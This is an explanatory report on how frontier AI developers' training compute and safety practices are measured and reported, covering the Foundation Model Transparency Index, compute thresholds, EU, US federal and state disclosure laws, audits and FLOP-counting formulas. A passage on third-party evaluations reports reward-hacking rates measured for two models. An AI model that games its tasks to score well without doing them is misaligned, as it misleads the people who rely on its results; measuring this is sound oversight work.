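# Measuring AI developers' compute and safety practices under changing reporting rules

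## What is being measured, and what would make the figures reliable?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders judge them largely by figures for the computation that goes into a model and accounts of what the company does to keep the model from causing severe harm. Most of this information comes from self-reports, which developers issue to the public or to a regulator. Since 2023 governments have imposed reporting duties, which legally require developers to publish some of this information or give it to an authority, and have revised those duties more than once. Researchers compile the same information into scores, which journalists and officials treat as a record of how the industry behaves.

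One such score comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since October 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve many different applications.) The researchers check each company's disclosures against 100 yes-or-no questions and give a point for each yes. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40.69. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented the drop simply as a decline in disclosure. In Brazil, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) put the drop in its headline and warned much later in the article that the criteria had changed.

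Only nine of the 100 questions in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index were unchanged from 2024. The research team had reworked 36, and the other 55 were new. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered 14 developers. Five of those were absent from the 2025 edition, which added four others, including the first two from China. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the scorers, but in 2025 only seven of 13 did. The research team searched public sources for the other six, which scored about half as high as the seven that wrote reports.

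Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency deteriorated, but they list the new questions, new companies and new reporting method as possible contributors. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to show whether developers become more or less transparent over time, but it also announced that later editions would adjust the questions, which makes scores harder to compare across editions.

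### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that threshold in a week would take roughly 53,000 A100s at full rated speed, and more in practice because chips rarely sustain that speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting enough chip time to reach it would cost around $7 million, assuming a rental price they call optimistic and excluding staff and earlier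 experiments.

Regulators care about training compute because it correlates, through several steps, with risk. Models trained with more compute tend to reach a lower loss, a measure of prediction error (for a language model, roughly how badly it guesses the next piece of text). Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and more people come to depend on them. But these correlations are all imperfect. Some abilities appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and the danger from a capable model depends heavily on who wants to misuse it and how well society can respond. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

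They still defend the compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, as a first filter. They think it should pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that the closer look should mostly decide which safeguards those models need. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, which it cannot do for test results. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Cutting compute to escape a rule generally produces a weaker model, and because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms.

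More recent evidence partly supports this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable on six benchmarks for a given amount of compute in pre-training, the main training run. The researchers fitted curves to earlier models and tested them on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models that fell under the curve came within 2% of the expected share. In mathematics, the best score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising over time.

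Inference, the computation a model uses to answer rather than to learn, is probably the bigger problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the existing thresholds count training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. Yet a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. These figures look illustrative rather than measured, but if they are roughly right, a 10^25 threshold would cover the first model but not the second.

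### Safety practices, and why outsiders see so little of them

A safety practice is anything a developer does to find or limit severe harm from its models. The most familiar kind is testing before release. Others include safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output, and security to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Decision rules set in advance what level of risk would stop a release, and incident procedures govern what happens when something goes wrong. Developers describe these practices mainly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing and responding to severe risks. A system card reports a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release.

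Unlike compute, safety practices have no natural unit, so researchers count disclosures about them. Wan and colleagues found that four of their 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards work. Seven stated the risk thresholds they use, and eight described how they protect their model weights. The low counts are hard to interpret because outsiders can't tell whether a company without a point for risk testing tested thoroughly without disclosing it or didn't test at all.

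Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that details of safeguards can help people break them, and that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons. The paper also notes that some systems may run only inside the company, where nobody else can test them. Few companies in any industry would publish records of how managers weighed a safety concern against a launch date. When a developer does publish a test result, readers seldom learn the exact test conditions or whether someone softened an unwelcome finding.

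But developers also have a self-interested reason to publish good capability scores, which help to sell a product, and to withhold lists of risks, which, as Wan and colleagues observe, could become evidence in a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as grounds for withholding other information, disclosed enough about protecting their weights to earn that point, which is a reason to doubt that security explains every omission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state, named safety and security practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

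### From a training run to a published number

In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025, when the index covered its newer model, Jamba 1.6, the company did not disclose a figure. Several steps must succeed before a figure like this reaches readers.

A compute figure starts with a large number of chips running for some length of time. For Jurassic-2, its earlier model, AI21 reported 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's own AI chips. Someone then has to keep a record, but according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use in training. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider may hold part of the record. Wan and colleagues ran into this problem with energy use, and now give the point to a developer that says it lacks the data and names the firm that holds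 it.

The figure also depends on which computation is counted. It may include only the final training run, or also the failed attempts and small experiments before it. The 2025 index has a separate question for each. Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a finished model's behaviour, while a recital of the EU's AI Act counts it, along with computation used to generate artificial training data. There was no standard method when Heim and Koessler wrote, so two honest employees could calculate different totals from the same log.

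The company then decides whether to publish its figure. Google endorses the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so it can presumably produce a figure. It declines to release one because, it says, FLOP counts combined with other details could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its approach. AI21's disclosures became vaguer. Its 2025 report gave "about 1,500 processors" and an approximate split between suppliers instead of exact chip counts.

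An outside check may follow, but it doesn't necessarily test whether the figure is correct. For the index, two researchers separately scored all 1,300 combinations of company and question and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then respond, and scores had risen by 9.71 points on average by the end of that process. The scoring tests whether a disclosure answers the question. The compute question is whether the company discloses the amount, so a wrong number in the right form would presumably earn the same point as a correct one. To test the 6.00 × 10^23 figure itself, someone would need the provider's records, or would need to know how long the chips ran and at what fraction of their rated speed.

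Publication can also introduce small errors. The 2025 average of 40.69 appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and in the press, although it rounds to 41.

### Four qualities of a reliable figure

A reliable figure must first be accurate, meaning that it matches the thing counted. Wan and colleagues print Anthropic's score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, and Meta's as both 31 and 28. The 13 scores give the published average only with the higher number in each pair, so the lower ones are probably left over from an earlier draft.

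A figure must also be valid, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure. Help Net Security reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database counts only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so its total could rise even if systems failed no more often. The transparency index has a similar limit, since a company could earn points by candidly describing poor security.

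Coverage is the set of developers, models, activities and events that a measurement includes. The 2025 index leaves out ten of the 23 companies contacted, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and scores each remaining company on one flagship model. It does not cover models that developers keep for internal use.

Last, figures are comparable over time only if they measure the same thing in the same way. A change in definition, coverage or method that prevents this is a series break, and 91 new or altered questions out of 100 certainly make one. Analysts can partly correct for the break with a matched panel, which includes only the developers present in both periods and compares each with its own earlier figures. For 2024 and 2025, that leaves nine companies. The panel corrects for the change in membership but not for the change in questions.

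These qualities often conflict. Under the old questions, a developer could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", which is uninformative. The new version requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for, which makes the score more valid but harder to compare with earlier scores. Adding the Chinese companies improved coverage but also made the trend less comparable. A break in the series can therefore be a sign that the measurement improved.

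### Self-reports, evaluations and audits

A figure's credibility also depends on who produced it. A developer reporting on itself has the best access to the facts but an obvious interest in how they look. Most outsiders have less stake in the results but also less access to the facts.

In a third-party evaluation, an outside body tests a model. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, recently did this with a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Because one organisation tested every model, these rates are easier to compare than figures from each developer's own system card. Some evaluators also test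 models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit government institutes in the UK and US with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. However, testing a model reveals very little about who inside the company could copy its weights, or whether managers followed their own release rules.

A third-party audit is meant to address those questions. An outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues say this information can include governance records, staff interviews and data on how the company allocates its compute. Part of the work is verifying specific claims, and they give a training compute figure as an example. Evaluators could test AI21's model for months without learning whether the figure of 6.00 × 10^23 was right, while an auditor with access to the logs could probably find out. However, audits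 vary in how much they take on the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

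## What must developers report, and what did each rule change add or remove?

To check a compute figure, an auditor needs the developer's records, and someone must have a right to see them. Between 2023 and 2026, the US government, the EU and three American states wrote rules that use training compute to decide which developers must report. None requires developers to publish the compute figure itself. The rules differ in what else developers must report, who receives the reports, and the penalty for a false one.

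The American laws mostly concern catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU's concept of systemic risk is broader and includes large-scale harm to public health, fundamental rights or society.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they report | Public or confidential | Who checks | Penalty for a false statement |
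|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large computing clusters | Training plans, security, test results; location and power of clusters | Confidential | Commerce Department | None in the order; general federal law on false statements |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that signed | Safety frameworks and how they apply them | Public, with exceptions | Nobody by right | None |
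| EU AI Act, August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Technical documentation and a summary of training content; above the threshold, also serious incidents | Training summary public; most of the rest confidential | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for a false answer to an information request |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Companies that sign | Safety framework and a risk report on each model above the threshold | Full versions confidential; some public summaries | AI Office, often with outside evaluators | None separate from the Act |
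| California SB 53, January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million annual revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, incidents, risks from internal use | Frameworks and model reports public; incidents and internal use confidential | Attorney general, after the event | Up to $1 million, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus ownership | Mixed | New state office; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
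| Illinois SB 315, January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus an annual audit | Redacted audit public; incidents go to the state | Independent auditor; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations generally |
| California SB 813, AB 1405 and Order N-9-26, September 2026 | Auditors | Qualifications, methods and funding | Partly public register | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register; referral for enforcement |
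| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | At the companies' discretion | Outside auditor and board committee | None |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Model reports, frameworks, audits, incidents, risks from internal use | Mixed | Auditor; licensed verifier for the largest; Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day, for a model report |

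### The federal duty of 2023 and the promises made in Seoul

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies. Anyone developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected their model weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

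The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster of chips in one data centre with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that threshold would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100s at their rated speed. Such a cluster could in principle perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

The duty applied to training, so it covered models that a company might never release. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so the duty applied mostly to future models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

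In January 2025, the government lost its right to regular information about planned training runs, unreleased models and large clusters. The reports had been confidential, so the public lost very little, and a chart of public disclosures would show no break at that date.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would treat as intolerable. The commitments had no compute threshold and applied to any company that signed, so they covered firms such as China's Zhipu AI and South Korea's Samsung.

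The commitments made it normal for developers to publish safety frameworks. Companies could still withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they promised to share more with governments in those cases. The commitments gave no one the right to check whether companies kept these promises. Between January and August 2025, they were the closest thing American developers had to a common reporting standard.

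The Paris deadline makes the number of published frameworks hard to interpret. Some companies that published around February 2025 may have written new rules to meet it, while others may have published rules they already followed.

### The EU rules

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, including the training compute and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from this documentation requirement, but all providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

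Above the 10^25 threshold, a provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission must publish a list of these models. Readers could infer only that a listed model probably exceeds 10^25, since the Commission can also designate models that used less compute.

The EU Act covered more of the models on sale than the American order did. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold but below the American one. However, the Act generally applies once a company puts a model on the EU market. One of its recitals excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The duty to notify can begin before release, because it starts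 when the company knows that a model will pass the threshold. But a company that never intends to sell the model may have no duty to notify.

Older models are another gap, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. AI21 stopped disclosing training compute with Jamba 1.6. Because it released that model in March 2025, the Act doesn't yet require it to document the figure, even for the AI Office. The share of models with full documentation will grow as companies replace old models, and it will probably jump in August 2027, when the remaining older models lose their exemption.

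The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model above the threshold. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way, so the list of signatories doesn't reliably show which companies have reporting duties.

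The Code probably added more confidential reporting than public reporting. A developer that once put everything it was willing to disclose in a system card now also writes a longer report for the regulator. If its system cards became shorter, an outsider couldn't tell whether the company was testing less or giving the details only to the regulator.

### The AI Office's first requests

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine a provider that ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but other accounts give 24 August. The 24th, a Monday, seems the likelier date for official letters because the 29th was a Saturday.

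Some of the letters asked about safety: how providers secure their models, whether independent evaluators test them, and how providers monitor them after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Separate letters went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-content summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. This gives a rough idea of how incomplete disclosure was a year after the duty began, but some of the companies may not have violated it, because those with only older models do not owe a summary until August 2027.

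A provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its sale. The letters about safety will mostly inform the regulator, since the answers are confidential. The other letters could lead many providers to publish summaries in late 2026. That would be a real gain in disclosure, but weak evidence of whether the companies had become more careful with data.

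### Should the EU raise its threshold?

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act.

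The case for raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold is that it no longer singles out the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of renting that much compute suggests that many firms can now afford to cross the threshold. If many do, the AI Office would have to spread its staff over dozens of models well behind the best ones, and smaller companies would face duties designed for the largest.

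There are also good reasons to hesitate. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping up with the technology and giving companies predictable law. A given amount of training compute also yields a more capable model now than it did in 2023, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP may be far from the frontier and still more dangerous than any model available when legislators chose the threshold.

The Act already lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a capable model below it. So the Commission could raise the threshold and still cover exceptional models by designating them. But it would need evidence about those models, and the threshold exists partly to make developers supply that evidence.

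Raising the threshold to 10^26 would create a break in the EU's incident data. The provider of a model at 5 × 10^25 would still have to supply documentation and a training summary, but it would no longer have to report serious incidents unless the Commission designated the model. The number of reported incidents could then fall even if models failed just as often.

### California, New York and Illinois

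Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part.

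SB 53 turned some of the voluntary Seoul promises into legal duties for the largest American developers. Smaller companies can fall outside the law regardless of their safety practices. In the law's findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, but it left those models to later laws.

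SB 53 also restored reporting to government about models used only inside a company. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both these summaries and incident reports are confidential. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The state may therefore know that a particular company is worried about an unreleased model without anyone else outside the company knowing.

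Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, developers may redact even the public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must generally describe what they removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. They are not required to send the original to the state.

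The ban on false statements is unusually broad. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, whether in a required document or elsewhere. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban on statements about risk covers smaller developers too, but only large developers face the civil penalty.

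SB 53 does not require an audit. In Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 writers, the law's logic is to let companies design their own safety practices while government verifies what they claim. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. It treats several basic matters as still open, including which companies should be covered and how detailed their frameworks should be. If officials settle these differently in 2027 than in 2026, the reports could change without any amendment to the law. (Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports.)

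New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's model, but it also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and requires them to tell the state who owns them. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

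Accounts differ somewhat on who the New York law covers. In a comparison on Mondaq, a law firm says New York adds a condition of more than $100 million in compute costs and sets catastrophic risk at 100 casualties, where California uses 50. Those conditions were in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's, so the comparison may describe an earlier version. If so, New York adds few developers to those already reporting in California. The law mainly gives another state access to similar information and creates an office to read it on an ongoing basis.

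Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It uses California's compute and revenue thresholds, so it too covers few new developers, but it adds an annual third-party audit. According to the law firm's account on Mondaq, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and explain any deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

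Illinois also requires large developers to address the risks of internal use in their frameworks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Part of their approach to unreleased models should therefore become public, although the models themselves may remain secret.

The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028. Published audits of large developers could go from almost none in 2027 to one per company in 2028. Anyone who measures good practice by the number of audits would see a sudden improvement. Some of it might be real, as companies fix problems before an audit, but the law would determine when it appeared.

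The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that these efforts rest on executive action, not a statute. The state duties remain in force for now, but a court could still strike one down.

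### Rules for auditors, and a White House promise

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency from January 2029. Auditors must list their certifications and services and keep their audit reports for at least ten years. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to another law firm's account on Mondaq.

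SB 813 lets auditors with recognised expertise seek a credential as independent verification organisations. These organisations will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding that could affect their independence. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant but not decisive. More companies may therefore buy audits as protection against lawsuits.

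The two laws will let anyone reading an audit look up the firm that did it, but they create no general duty to publish audits. They also don't cover any additional developers or models.

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for the credential by 1 May 2027. The law firm's account gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for opening the register. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several stronger measures, but did not impose them. These include stationing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies and having them verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, which would reach much further into a company than checking documents at the end of the year.

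On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in Seoul, did not join. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), described commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

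The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but it could lead to audits at some companies before Illinois requires them in 2028. These audits may remain private, and the accord itself sets no penalty for false statements about them. Outsiders will get no new data from the accord until the companies publish something.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a statutory federal reporting duty that a new president could not simply revoke. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and give most of the responsibility to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

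All of these developers would publish a report with each new model. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, which is harder than checking whether it follows its own framework.

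The federal and state lists of large developers would differ. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the federal bill but not in California, where the revenue threshold is $500 million. An industrial company with $10 billion in annual revenue that spent $400 million on AI over the same period, including on one model above 10^26 operations, would be large in California but not under the federal bill. Moving from state to federal reports would therefore add some developers and remove others, even if nobody's behaviour changed.

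The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency when doing so, even though such improvements are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. Any change by regulation could therefore only reduce coverage, and researchers would need a matched panel to avoid mistaking that drop in coverage for a decline in reporting.

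Under the bill, the public report on each model would include its uses, restrictions, risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the report would also cover capabilities, but the bill's own list has no separate entry for capabilities or for training compute. The Under Secretary would publish a register of large developers, so the public would at least learn which companies had started or completed a training run covered by the 10^26 threshold.

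A developer could delay the public report if it deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary received the report. Developers could also redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which California's redaction rule does not mention. They would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, whereas California only requires them to keep one. Compared with SB 53, these rules would probably give the government more information but might give the public less.

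The drafting is less clear on audits. One clause would have the company send the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, but the general rule on redactions would entitle the Under Secretary to the full version. The difference matters because the redacted passages could well contain the findings an official most needs.

The federal government would receive information about models used only inside a company for the first time since January 2025. Large developers would send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. For very large developers, the verification organisation would also examine internal use, with access to staff and unredacted records, and report at least every six months. The public would learn much less. For example, the Under Secretary's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymised and aggregated information on incidents.

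The bill's main ban on false statements is narrower than California's because it would apply only to the report on each model, and only if the developer knowingly gave inaccurate information or a false impression. The penalty could reach $1 million a day. False information in a company's registration would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says a separate clause would ban material misrepresentations in the verification process. A misleading claim about catastrophic risk in a blog post could break California's rule without breaking any of these.

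The bill is not law. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The hearing does not seem to have taken place by early December. OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

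Trahan meanwhile began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of the new version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The full text was still unavailable on 29 November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without a comprehensive federal law. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

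The biggest change concerns state laws. The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. If courts agreed that the bar covers those laws, the state reports could stop soon after they began, and federal reports with different coverage would replace them. Trahan's revision would let a state keep any law that is more protective than the federal one. Developers might then report to several governments under different definitions. This would be more work for them, but researchers could compare the old and new reports over the same period.

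The revision would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Much of that work happens inside companies before any release. The EU's rules cover that stage least, and California receives only a confidential summary of the risks.

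## How is training compute counted, and how far apart can honest counts be?

A developer has to estimate its training compute before it can tell which of these rules apply to it. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two formulas for the estimate. One uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations but doesn't give a formula.

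### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based formula multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is one chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed partway through, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

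The annex works through the example of an unnamed image-generating model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, the formula gives about 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

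But the 50% utilisation figure is an assumption. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. If image models are similar, the same chip-hours could amount to between 4.3 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

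The peak speed can also cause errors because it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak, so a developer that trained with 16-bit numbers but looked up the 8-bit speed would report twice the true figure. When a developer runs several processes at different precisions on the same chips and can't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the format with the fewest bits, even though this may overstate the total.

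### Counting from the model

The architecture-based formula needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training, including repeats. One model in the annex trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the European Commission uses a D of about 10 trillion.

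The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. A language model mostly multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, so when it processes a token (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then runs a backward pass to work out how to reduce the model's error. For each parameter, it does one multiplication and addition to carry the error back to the previous layer, and another to work out how to adjust the parameter. That adds four operations, for a total of six. If the developer freezes some parameters so that training can't change them, the software doesn't have to calculate their adjustments, and they need only four operations each.

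The formula is an approximation for large, dense transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. The formula omits the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. But only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. A model trained mostly on long texts would need the detailed calculation.

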